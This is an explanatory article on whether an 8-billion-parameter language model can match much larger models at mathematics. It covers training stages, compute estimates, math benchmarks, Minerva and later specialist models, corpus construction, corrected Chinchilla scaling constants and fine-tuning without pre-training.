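# Can an 8-billion-parameter model compete with much larger models at mathematics?

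## What would it mean for an 8-billion-parameter model to compete?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It reads a passage in units called tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 8 billion parameters, or 8B for short, is small by current standards. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, one of the models evaluated in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), has 2.4 trillion, 300 times as many. Small models cost far less to run, so it matters whether extra training in one field can make them as good as large ones in that field. Mathematics suits this kind of training because a program can check many of the answers.

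In 2021, making models larger seemed an impractical way to make them good at mathematics. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) extrapolated from the trend between model size and scores on contest problems, and estimated that reaching 40% would take about 10³⁵ parameters. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) made a similar estimate of 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80% on much easier school problems. Both estimates held the training method fixed and varied only model size. The following year, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a Google model trained further on mathematical text. With 62.5 billion parameters and a vote among many attempts, it passed 40% on the contest problems. Training had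 mattered much more than the forecasts allowed for. That result doesn't show how far training can improve an 8B model, which depends on what the training consists of.

### The training stages

An invented example is the problem of finding the last digit of 7⁵⁰. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1. Since 50 is two more than a multiple of 4, the answer is the last digit of 7² = 49, which is 9.

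**Pre-training**, the first stage, produces a base model by training the model on a very large body of general text, which may include a forum page where someone works through this problem. At each position on the page, the model produces probabilities for the next token, and the training program compares them with the actual next token. Suppose the page lists the digits and continues "and then the pattern", and the next token is "repeats", to which the model gave a probability of 0.2. The error, or cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so here it is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. The program calculates which direction to shift each parameter to reduce the loss, then shifts them all slightly. Once the probability has risen to 0.8, the loss is 0.22. The procedure doesn't mark the page as mathematics or its answer as right, so a page with the wrong answer would change the parameters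 just as much.

**Continued pre-training**, or mid-training, repeats the same procedure on different text. The forum page may appear again, but this time among millions of other pages of mathematics rather than recipes and news. Minerva's extra training was continued pre-training.

In **supervised fine-tuning** (SFT), the model trains on the problem followed by a complete written solution: the cycle of four digits, the remainder of 2, and the answer 9. Cobbe and colleagues use the same objective as in pre-training, so the adjustment is calculated the same way, but every example is now a problem with its solution. If a stronger model wrote the solutions, the process is called distillation, with the stronger model as teacher and the weaker one as student.

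**Reinforcement learning on checked answers** needs only the final answer to each problem, not a written solution. For a problem whose answer is 9, the model might be given the problem alone and write eight attempts, of which three end in 9, four in 3 and one in 7. A checking program gives a reward of 1 to each attempt whose final answer matches the stored one and 0 to the rest. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the three correct attempts more probable and those of the other five less probable. Because the program checks only the final answer, an attempt that reaches 9 through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

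Domain fine-tuning, in the broad sense, includes any of these three later stages when its material is mathematics. A developer may use one or more of them, so "fine-tuned for mathematics" can describe very different amounts of work.

After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the model answers a question by writing one token after another. The working it writes before its final answer is called its reasoning trace. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6B model to answer school problems without writing out this working, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. But in the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues found that models were less accurate on contest problems when they wrote out their steps first. The most likely explanation is that written steps help a model only once most of them are sound.

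### What the computation costs

Two rules of thumb, both from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the computation for a model with N parameters:

- Training on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations.
- Generating text takes about 2 × N operations per token.

The factor of 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each parameter takes part in for every token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the loss would respond to small changes in the parameters and in the inputs to each layer. Calculating both sets of gradients takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, according to the derivation in *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for programming. That gives 2N + 4N = 6N.

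The smallest Minerva model, for example, has 8.63 billion parameters, and its continued pre-training covered 164 billion tokens. That training took about 6 × 8.63 × 10⁹ × 164 × 10⁹ ≈ 8.5 × 10²¹ operations. Writing a 1,000-token solution takes about 2 × 8.63 × 10⁹ × 1,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, so the continued pre-training used as much computation as writing about 490 million such solutions.

Both rules leave out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the earlier ones, and this part grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect it because they worked with texts of 1,024 tokens. For a model with the dimensions of the 8B Minerva, their fuller formula puts the omitted part at under 2% of the computation the rules count when the text is that long, but at nearly half when it is 32,000 tokens. The simple rule therefore underestimates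 the computation for models that write very long reasoning traces.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, the active ones, for any one token, so N in both rules stands for the active parameters. The "A95B" in the Qwen model's name means 95 billion active parameters. By the rule, it needs about 12 times as much compute per token as an 8B model, although it has 300 times as many parameters in total.

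### Four comparisons

Whether a small model competes at mathematics depends on what it is compared with. Claims about small models' mathematical ability involve at least four different comparisons, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

| The 8B specialist against | What differs | What a win would mean |
|---|---|---|
| (a) its own base model | Mathematical training | The training works |
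| (b) a large general model without mathematical training | Size and training, in opposite directions | Training can make up for size |
| (c) a large model with the same mathematical training | Size | Extra size brings nothing on this test |
| (d) the best large model of the day | Size, data, method and often the computation per answer | The small model can stand in for the leader on this test |

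The answer can differ for each. In an early example with very small models, Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-2 models extra pre-training on mathematical exercises. The smallest, with 0.1B parameters, scored 5.4% on their contest problems, while a 13B GPT-3 model without that training scored 5.6%. The extra training therefore nearly made up for a 130-fold difference in size. Size still helped when both models had the extra training, since a 1.5B GPT-2 scored 6.9%. Every score was below 7%, so this is weak evidence about mathematical ability, but it shows how the answer to (b) can be yes while the answer to (c) is no.

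Two of the comparisons in the table are less clear-cut than they look. A general model "without mathematical training" has still been trained on some mathematics, because general text contains it, but it hasn't had the additional mathematical training. "The same training" can mean the same number of tokens or the same amount of computation. Google's largest Minerva model, with 540 billion parameters, was trained on 26 billion tokens during continued pre-training, less than a sixth as many as the 8B model, but by the 6 × N × D rule this took about ten times the computation.

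The best large models keep improving, so a small model can catch up with last year's best without getting any closer to this year's. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that o4-mini, the strongest model on their tests in May 2025, would score 17.6% on the research-level questions they now use, against 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The size of GPT-6.1 Sol is also unknown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive systems. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they publish, Google, OpenAI and xAI were among six developers that scored no points for basic information about the model, a category that includes its size. Exact size ratios can be calculated only for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters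 themselves. An 8B model is one three-hundredth the size of the largest Qwen model, but its size relative to GPT-6.1 Sol can only be guessed.

### The tests

Five tests, or families of tests, supply most of the scores. From easiest to hardest:

**GSM8K** has about 8,500 school word problems, 1,000 of them for testing. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues, who commissioned the problems, thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a problem in which Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The answer, the total number of clips she sold, is 48 + 24 = 72.

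**MATH** holds 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, at five levels of difficulty, with 5,000 set aside for testing. Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students 20 MATH problems each, allowing an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. Researchers often use **MATH-500**, a sample of 500 MATH problems, because it takes less compute, as in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025).

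**AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a three-hour, 15-question test for students who did very well in an earlier round. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets two versions a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The two versions have 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points of a model's score.

**HMMT** is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. Its February round has individual tests in algebra, geometry and combinatorics, each with ten short-answer problems. HMMT's *Testing Information* puts their difficulty between the middle of the AIME and a national olympiad.

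**ArXivMath** takes its questions from new research papers. Dekoninck and colleagues publish a new set nearly every month, so few models can have been trained on the answers. Since August 2026 they have favoured questions that were open until the source paper settled them. The first set, from December 2025, includes roughly this problem. Points are joined by one-way arrows, with at most one arrow between any two points and at most four arrows at any point. What share of the points must be deleted, in the worst case, to break every closed loop? The answer is 3/7.

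The contests in the middle of this list have become too easy for the top models. Dekoninck and colleagues report that these models have near-perfect scores on AIME and HMMT, and consider such contests mainly useful now for testing smaller models and new methods. They therefore suit this comparison, but when a large model scores close to 100% on the AIME, a small model can nearly match it there and still be far behind on harder problems.

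Unless a paper states otherwise, a score usually means **pass@1**, the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so one attempt is a noisy measure, and evaluators average over several. *MathArena* (2025), the first paper from the project behind ArXivMath, used four attempts per problem. Suppose four attempts at the last-digit problem give 9, 9, 3 and 7, and the correct answer is 9. Pass@1 counts the problem as half solved. A majority vote, which takes the most common final answer, counts it as solved. So does pass@4, which requires only one of the four attempts to be right. Comparing a small model's majority-vote score with a large model's pass@1 therefore mixes two different measures and hides the extra computation used for the vote.

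All five tests require an answer that a program can compare with a stored one, but much of mathematics does not produce such answers. Dekoninck and colleagues had to drop HMMT problems that asked for a proof or a construction when they prepared the set for models. The MAA requires proofs in the round after the AIME, the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems in nine hours. Final answers also don't measure how well a model frames a conjecture or explains an idea.

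A right answer also doesn't guarantee right reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues read the 62B Minerva's solutions to 100 MATH problems and estimated that 8% of the correct answers rested on incomplete or faulty reasoning. The share was 30% at the hardest level. The ArXivMath problem about arrows is a more extreme case. About 90% of the attempts gave the wrong answer, 2/5, which follows from a simple network of five points. The rest found the right network, which has seven points, and gave the correct answer, 3/7, but none of them correctly proved that no other network is worse.

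## Can extra training on mathematical text lift an 8B model past a larger general one?

Google's 2022 Minerva experiment comes close to a direct test. Lewkowycz and colleagues took Google's three general PaLM language models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and continued pre-training them on mathematical text to produce the Minerva models. They reported scores from before and after, so readers can compare a small model that had the extra training with a large one that didn't.

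### The Minerva experiment

The mathematical text contained 38.5 billion tokens, with 17.5 billion from web pages with formulas and 21 billion from research papers on the preprint server arXiv. Each source made up 47.5% of the tokens the models processed during the extra training, and the other 5% was general text from PaLM's original training data.

The three models trained on very different amounts of text. The 8B model trained on 164 billion tokens, covering the web pages about 4.5 times and the papers 3.7 times. The 62B model trained on 109 billion tokens, and the 540B model on only 26 billion, less than one full pass through the collection.

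Two of the four tests were MATH and GSM8K. OCWCourses has 272 undergraduate problems from MIT's free course materials, in subjects such as chemistry, astronomy and differential equations. MMLU-STEM has multiple-choice questions on science, engineering and mathematics, where guessing scores about 25%. These are the scores, in per cent, for one attempt at each problem:

| Test | PaLM 8B | Minerva 8B | PaLM 62B | Minerva 62B | PaLM 540B | Minerva 540B |
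|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5 | 14.1 | 4.4 | 27.6 | 8.8 | 33.6 |
| OCWCourses | 1.5 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 12.9 | 7.1 | 17.6 |
| GSM8K | 4.1 | 16.2 | 33.0 | 52.4 | 56.5 | 58.8 |
| MMLU-STEM | 22.0 | 35.6 | 39.1 | 53.9 | 58.7 | 63.9 |

Minerva 8B beat the general PaLM 540B on MATH, by 14.1% to 8.8%. They were about level on the university problems, at 7.7% and 7.1%, a difference of roughly two problems. Minerva 8B scored far below PaLM 540B on the other two tests, and its GSM8K score was less than half that of even the smaller PaLM 62B.

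Mathematical training nearly quadrupled the 540B model's MATH score but raised its GSM8K score by only 2.3 points, which suggests why the results split this way. GSM8K problems are everyday stories with simple arithmetic, and a very large model had probably learned most of what they need from general text. MATH's contest problems depend on notation and techniques that are rarer in general text, so the model had more to learn from the extra training.

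The 8B model also took much less computation to train than the 540B model it beat on MATH. PaLM's pre-training data contained more than 100 billion tokens. Suppose both PaLM models had read exactly 100 billion. By the 6 × N × D rule, pre-training the 540B model would have taken 6 × 540.35 × 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations. The 8B model would have read those 100 billion tokens and then 164 billion more, taking 6 × 8.63 × 10⁹ × 264 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10²² operations. On these figures, the large model took about 24 times as much computation to train, and the ratio rises if pre-training was longer. The large model also uses about 63 times as much computation to generate each token.

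In the four comparisons in the first section, Minerva 8B clearly beat its own base model. Against a large general model, it won one test, drew one and lost two. It lost all four to Minerva 540B, a large model with the same kind of mathematical training, scoring 14.1% to 33.6% on MATH. Minerva 540B was the strongest model in the study and the best of its day, and its extra training had taken about 8.4 × 10²² operations, ten times as many as Minerva 8B's. Minerva 8B also trailed OpenAI's general model davinci-002, which scored 19.1% on MATH.

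Lewkowycz and colleagues compared the 8B and 62B Minerva models on 216 problems where only one of the two had settled on the right answer. The 62B model was right on 201 of them and the 8B model on 15. On the 201 problems the 8B model missed, it reasoned wrongly in 82 cases, miscalculated in 70, misunderstood the question in 22 and relied on a false fact in 16. Missing knowledge therefore explains few of its errors. The larger model was mainly better at carrying out the steps reliably.

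Fine-tuning on contest problems alone improved the small model much less than training on broader mathematical text. When Lewkowycz and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 8B on MATH's training problems, its score rose from 1.5% to 5.6% at best, well short of Minerva 8B's 14.1%. This run was far shorter than Minerva's, at under a billion tokens, but a longer one would mostly have repeated the same 7,500 problems. Fine-tuning Minerva 8B on those problems did not improve its score.

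### Keeping the formulas

Google didn't release Minerva or its training text, so other groups had to build their own collections. They found that the usual programs for turning web pages into plain text damage the mathematics on those pages.

Suppose a web page states that the last digit of 7⁵⁰ is 9, and tags in the page's code mark the 50 as a superscript. A program that deletes the tags leaves "750", and a model trained on the result learns that the last digit of 750 is 9. *MegaMath* (2025), a later collection, avoids this by converting superscripts and subscripts into LaTeX, a notation for typing formulas.

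Other formulas disappear entirely. Some pages show formulas as images, but many more use MathJax, a program that runs in the reader's browser and turns LaTeX into displayed formulas. Most open collections start from Common Crawl, a public web archive that stores pages before MathJax has run. The formulas on these pages are still ordinary text between dollar signs or other markers, and the extraction program has to work out which markers each page uses. In *OpenWebMath*, Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023) found very few of the ready-made formula tags that Google had relied on. They suspect that Google's copies of web pages differ from Common Crawl's.

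*Nemotron-CC-Math*, by Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), reports the experiment that most clearly shows how much this matters for an 8B model. They took page addresses from four earlier mathematical collections and fetched the original pages again. They converted each page with Lynx, a text-only browser that keeps formulas and layout. Phi-4, a 14B language model, then removed menus and other clutter and rewrote every formula in LaTeX. Finally, a classifier kept the pages with the most useful mathematical reasoning.

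To test the result, they took one 8B model that had already trained on 9 trillion tokens and continued its training several times, changing only the mathematical collection, which made up 30% of the text. After 300 billion tokens, the scores were:

| Mathematical collection | Size (billion tokens) | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMath-Web | 263.9 | 31.6% | 78.2% |
| OpenWebMath | 14.7 | 34.2% | 76.4% |
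| FineMath-3+ | 34.0 | 34.6% | 79.5% |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | 133.3 | 44.2% | 80.1% |

The smaller collections are at a disadvantage because each run used about 90 billion mathematical tokens, which meant six passes through OpenWebMath. The fairest comparison is between MegaMath-Web and Nemotron-CC-Math-3+, since both were large enough to need no repetition. Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ is half the size of MegaMath-Web, but the model trained on it scored 12.6 points higher on MATH.

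Better-preserved formulas probably account for much of that difference. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 grade 100 pages found in all the collections, from 0 to 3, on how well each version preserved the mathematics. MegaMath scored 1.85 and the new collection 2.55. But Phi-4 also corrected typos and reworded some passages, and the classifier favoured school-level reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of formulas. GSM8K scores differed by less than two points between these two runs. As with Minerva, better mathematical text made far more difference to contest problems than to word problems.

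### Finding the pages

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues estimate that mathematical content makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl, so the pages are hard to find as well as hard to convert. Paster and colleagues had more than 200 billion documents to search, too many to examine closely, so they removed most of them with a quick check for signs of mathematics, such as common LaTeX commands.

For the rest, they built a classifier. They took several hundred thousand documents, recorded which ones contained common LaTeX commands, deleted the LaTeX, and trained the classifier to predict from the remaining words whether LaTeX had been there. It could therefore recognise mathematical writing even on pages whose formulas could not be recovered. After they also removed duplicates and poor-quality pages, 14.7 billion tokens remained.

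Paster and colleagues trained a 1.4B model from scratch on this text and compared it with Pythia 1.4B, a model of the same design trained on 300 billion tokens of general text. Their model predicted the text of GSM8K and MATH better, despite training on only a twentieth as many tokens. It was less consistently ahead at solving problems, scoring 5.6% against Pythia's 3.9% on the easiest MATH algebra but 16.7% against 21.8% on a set of arithmetic problems.

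A classifier finds only pages that resemble its examples. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dealt with this by repeating the search and widening the set of examples each time. Each round had four steps:

1. Train a simple text classifier to separate known mathematical pages from random ones. The first round used 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath and 500,000 random pages from Common Crawl.
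2. Score the 40 billion pages left in Common Crawl after removing duplicates, and keep those with the highest scores. In the first round this gave 40 billion tokens.
3. Look for websites where the classifier had picked out more than 10% of the pages, such as the forum MathOverflow. On these sites, people marked the sections that contain mathematics.
4. Add the pages in those sections that the classifier had missed to the examples, and start again.

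The third round had already found nearly 98% of the pages in the fourth, so the team stopped. The collection held 35.5 million pages and 120 billion tokens, almost seven times as many tokens as Minerva's web pages. The team removed any page that shared a run of ten words with a test problem.

Shao and colleagues then trained copies of a general 1.3B model on different collections, for 150 billion tokens each. The model scored 3.0% on MATH before this training. It reached 8.9% with OpenWebMath, 11.2% with Proof-Pile-2 (a mixture of web pages, papers and code) and 13.6% with the new collection. Repeated text again put the smaller collections at a disadvantage, but the new collection was already giving better results than Proof-Pile-2 after 50 billion tokens, when training had gone through Proof-Pile-2 only once.

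Training on a fourth collection, MathPile, gave a score of just 3.3%. More than 85% of MathPile consists of research papers. Shao and colleagues checked this result on a 7B programming model, which scored 12.5% on MATH before any extra training. Training on MathPile lowered its score to 11.5%, and training on another collection of papers lowered it to 11.1%. The reason may be that papers tend to skip the elementary steps that a contest solution needs, while people on forums often write them out. Shao and colleagues warn that they didn't test papers in combination with other text or on larger models, and they still gave papers a 10% share in their final model's training. But nearly half of Minerva's extra training text was research papers, so Google's experiment may have understated how much mathematical text can improve an 8B model.

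### Better text, better small models

Between 2023 and 2025, four research groups tested Google's approach with improved text on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Llemma* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, Llemma 7B. DeepSeekMath 7B followed in 2024, trained on the web pages that Shao and colleagues had collected. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented Alibaba's model the same year, and *JT-Math* (Hao, Chao and colleagues, 2025) presented China Mobile's a year later. All the scores below are for base models, before supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

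| Model | Started from | Mathematical text (tokens) | MATH | Larger model and its MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B | Code Llama 7B | 55 billion | 18.0% | Code Llama 34B: 12.2% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 120 billion | 36.2% | Minerva 540B: 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | over 1 trillion | 55.4% | Llama 3.1 405B: 53.8% |
| JT-Math-8B | JT-Coder 8B | 210 billion | 60.1% | Llama 3.1 405B: 53.8% |

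Llemma is the closest match to Minerva 8B. Azerbayev and colleagues trained it on 200 billion tokens, almost all from Proof-Pile-2, using about the same amount of computation as Minerva 8B (6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 200 × 10⁹ ≈ 8.4 × 10²¹ operations). It scored 18.0% on MATH, compared with Minerva's 14.1%. Part of that lead came from a better starting model. Llemma was built on Code Llama 7B, Meta's programming model, which scored 4.5% before the extra training, while Minerva was built on PaLM 8B, which scored 1.5%.

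Llemma 7B also beat Code Llama 34B, a model nearly five times its size that lacked the extra mathematical training. It scored higher on GSM8K too, by 36.4% to 29.6%, whereas Minerva 8B had not beaten the larger models on that test. Llemma 34B, though, reached 25.0% on MATH with only a quarter as many extra training tokens as the 7B model. About 7% of MATH's test questions overlapped with text in the training data, but the 34B model did no better on these than on the others.

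DeepSeekMath 7B went further and beat Minerva 540B, a model 77 times its size that also had extra mathematical training. It led by 2.6 points on MATH and 5.4 on GSM8K, but scored lower on the university problems, with 15.4% to Minerva's 17.6%. These results don't show that size had stopped mattering, because DeepSeekMath's extra training covered 500 billion tokens, more than half of them from the new web collection, while Minerva's covered 26 billion. Even so, DeepSeekMath's extra training took only about 2.1 × 10²² operations, a quarter of what Google had used for Minerva's. Minerva was also almost two years old by then. GPT-4 scored 52.9% on MATH, a level that DeepSeekMath approached only after further training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method introduced in the same paper.

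Three of the four models in the table started from programming models rather than general ones. Shao and colleagues tested this choice on their 1.3B model and found a small benefit. The model scored 15.3% on MATH after training on 400 billion tokens of code and 150 billion of mathematics, compared with 14.4% when general text replaced the code.

The Qwen model scored 55.4% on MATH, slightly above the 53.8% of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a general model of the same period that is 58 times as large. It also led on GSM8K, by 91.6% to 89.0%. But larger models had helped to write its training text. For the first version of their collection, with 700 billion tokens, Yang and colleagues used a general 72B model to extract and improve questions and answers from mathematical documents and to compose new ones. For the second version, which passed 1 trillion tokens, they used a 72B mathematics model to write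 more. Some of the small model's ability therefore came from models ten times its size, much as in distillation.

The gain from mathematical training had also shrunk by then. Training on the 700 billion tokens of the first version raised the MATH score of Alibaba's earlier 7B model from 44.2% to 50.4%, whereas Minerva's training had multiplied PaLM 8B's score by nine. The gain was probably smaller because general models' original training data already included much more mathematics. For example, the 8B model in NVIDIA's experiment had mathematical collections in its original 9 trillion tokens. Large general models without extra mathematical training were therefore much harder to beat in 2024 than in 2022, but small specialist models could still beat them on MATH.

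JT-Math-8B got the highest score of the four with a much smaller collection than Qwen's. Hao and colleagues tested each batch of text before accepting it, by swapping it into a 1.5B model's training data. If the model's scores fell, they filtered the batch again, and discarded it if it kept failing. More than half of the final 210 billion tokens covered understanding and solving problems, including step-by-step solutions. With that mix, continued pre-training looks a lot like supervised fine-tuning, so JT-Math-8B's 60.1% can't be credited only to training on text about mathematics. On GSM8K it scored 87.5%, behind Llama 3.1 405B.

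These wins don't show whether size still matters when models get the same training. The best evidence on that comes from the Qwen family, because Yang and colleagues trained three sizes on the same data. On the contest problems in MATH, the 1.5B model scored 49.8%, the 7B model 55.4% and the 72B model 66.8%. The 72B model's 11-point lead over the 7B model disappeared on the school problems in GSM8K, where the 7B model scored 91.6% and the 72B model 90.8%.

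The small specialists did worst on MMLU-STEM, which covers a wide range of sciences. Minerva 8B, Llemma 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B all scored lower on it than the larger models they had beaten on MATH. So did Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which beat Alibaba's general 72B model on MATH by 55.4% to 51.1% but trailed it on MMLU-STEM by 67.8% to 79.9%.

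## How much does the size of the training corpus matter?

Mathematical training builds on general pre-training, which developers have made much longer. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*). A developer who wants an 8B model can't add parameters but can train it on more text. How far this makes up for the model's smaller size depends on whether the developer adds text of any kind, adds more mathematics, repeats the same text, or uses better text.

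### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known estimate comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula to the losses the models ended with, and used their results to design a 70B model called Chinchilla, which gave the formula its name:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- **L** is the cross-entropy loss after pre-training, averaged over all the tokens of a general text.
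- **N** is the number of parameters and **D** the number of training tokens.
- **E** is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text. Some of it is unavoidable, because nobody can predict every next word.
- **A/N^α** is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters. The exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- **B/D^β** is the extra loss that comes from having a limited amount of text, and β does the same for it.

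The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. By the 6 × N × D rule, training a 540B model on 780 billion tokens takes about 3.5 times as much computation as training an 8B model on 15 trillion, as Meta did.

For the 8B model, N^α = (8 × 10⁹)^0.34 ≈ 2,328, so the size term is 406.4 / 2,328 ≈ 0.175. D^β = (15 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 4,890, so the text term is 410.7 / 4,890 ≈ 0.084. Adding E gives a loss of about 1.95. The same steps for the 540B model give a size term of 0.042, a text term of 0.192 and a loss of about 1.92. The two losses are nearly equal, and both correspond to a geometric average probability of between 14% and 15% for the correct next token.

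These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's figures, and the published formula fitted them badly. One cause was that β, which was 0.2849 in DeepMind's own files, had been rounded to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13% for a corpus of 100 billion tokens. The other was that the search for the best constants stopped too early. The standard procedure, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) sets out, starts from each of 4,500 points on a grid, improves the constants from there, and keeps the set with the smallest error. Hoffmann's team has confirmed that it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the search ended early.

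Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. It implies that the best use of a fixed amount of computation is about 20 training tokens per parameter. That agrees with DeepMind's two other methods of estimating the ratio and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla, whereas the published constants imply about 70. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes another fit, to 217 of the training runs. The three sets of constants give these results for the example:

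| Constants | Size term, 8B | Text term, 8B | Loss, 8B | Size term, 540B | Text term, 540B | Loss, 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.95 | 0.042 | 0.192 | 1.92 |
| Re-estimated in 2024 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.02 | 0.040 | 0.093 | 1.95 |
| Re-estimated in 2026 | 0.171 | 0.013 | 2.09 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 1.99 |

In all three fits, the 8B model's disadvantage from being smaller is about 0.13. Its extra 14 trillion tokens offset 0.11 of that with the original constants, 0.06 with the first correction and 0.04 with the second. The gap between the two models therefore roughly triples with the first correction and grows again with the second.

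The corrections also change how much more text could help the 8B model. With the published constants, it would match the 540B model after about 52 trillion tokens. With the 2024 constants, it never would, because its loss would still be 1.99 even with unlimited text. Both predictions are uncertain, since the standard error on B in the 2024 fit is 1,293, more than half the estimate. Both models are also about 30 times outside the range that DeepMind tested, the 540B model in parameters and the 8B model in tokens. Still, the corrected constants suggest that size matters more than the original formula implied.

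### Equal loss, unequal mathematics

Even if the two losses were identical, the models could differ greatly at mathematics, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which isn't mathematical. Suppose 1% of the tokens are mathematics and a model's loss on those falls from 1.5 to 1.0, a huge improvement. Its average loss falls by only 0.005, a sixth of the gap between 1.95 and 1.92.

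Solving a problem also requires many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 36% of 50-step solutions without an error, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 61%. A difference that is very small in an average over tokens can therefore be large in a test score.

The formula doesn't account for what the corpus contains, which can greatly affect mathematics scores. For *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained four 8B models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One model's corpus consisted of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, they replaced a fifth of that corpus with questions and worked answers, mostly mathematical. Since the formula takes only N and D, it gives all four models the same loss, about 2.08 with the 2024 constants. Yet their average scores on GSM8K and MATH-500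 ranged from 47.2% to 75.6%.

Lower loss doesn't guarantee better results after fine-tuning either. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Giles Thomas (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models, some of which had a lower loss on unseen text than OpenAI's 2019 original. After all the models were fine-tuned to follow instructions, OpenAI's consistently did better. The most likely reason seemed to be that OpenAI had trained on far more text than the optimal ratio of text to model size, so Thomas trained new models well past that ratio too, which helped little, if at all. Neither loss nor the amount of text explained the difference, though these were tiny models tested on following instructions, so the result doesn't bear directly on mathematics at 8B.

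### Fine-tuning without pre-training

In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) tested what a large corpus contributes by leaving it out. They took the designs of four general models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and prepared three versions of each. The first started from random parameters, with no pre-training. The second was briefly pre-trained on 10 billion tokens of general web text. The third was Alibaba's own base model, pre-trained on the full 18 trillion tokens.

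All twelve then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, on about 100 billion tokens. The material was OpenMathReasoning, a collection of about 3.2 million problems and solutions. The problems came from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics, and two strong reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, had written the solutions. The tests were the AIME papers of 2024 and 2025 and the HMMT rounds of February and November 2025, with 30 problems each. These are the average scores over the four contests, in per cent, from ten attempts at each problem:

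| Parameters | No pre-training | 10 billion tokens | 18 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.7 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3B | 24.9 | 30.1 | 45.9 |
| 7B | 27.1 | 39.2 | 47.9 |
| 14B | 29.0 | 42.2 | 44.8 |

The first column shows, surprisingly, that a 7B model that had never trained on ordinary prose solved more than a quarter of these problems. Alibaba's 7B base model, before any fine-tuning, solved 4.8%, even when the marking program accepted answers in any form.

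One AIME 2025 problem is to find the sum of all bases b > 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. In a solution that Hassid and colleagues print, the 14B model without pre-training rewrote 9b + 7 as 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 must divide 56. Since b is more than 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, which makes b 21 or 49. The model checked both values and gave the correct answer, 70.

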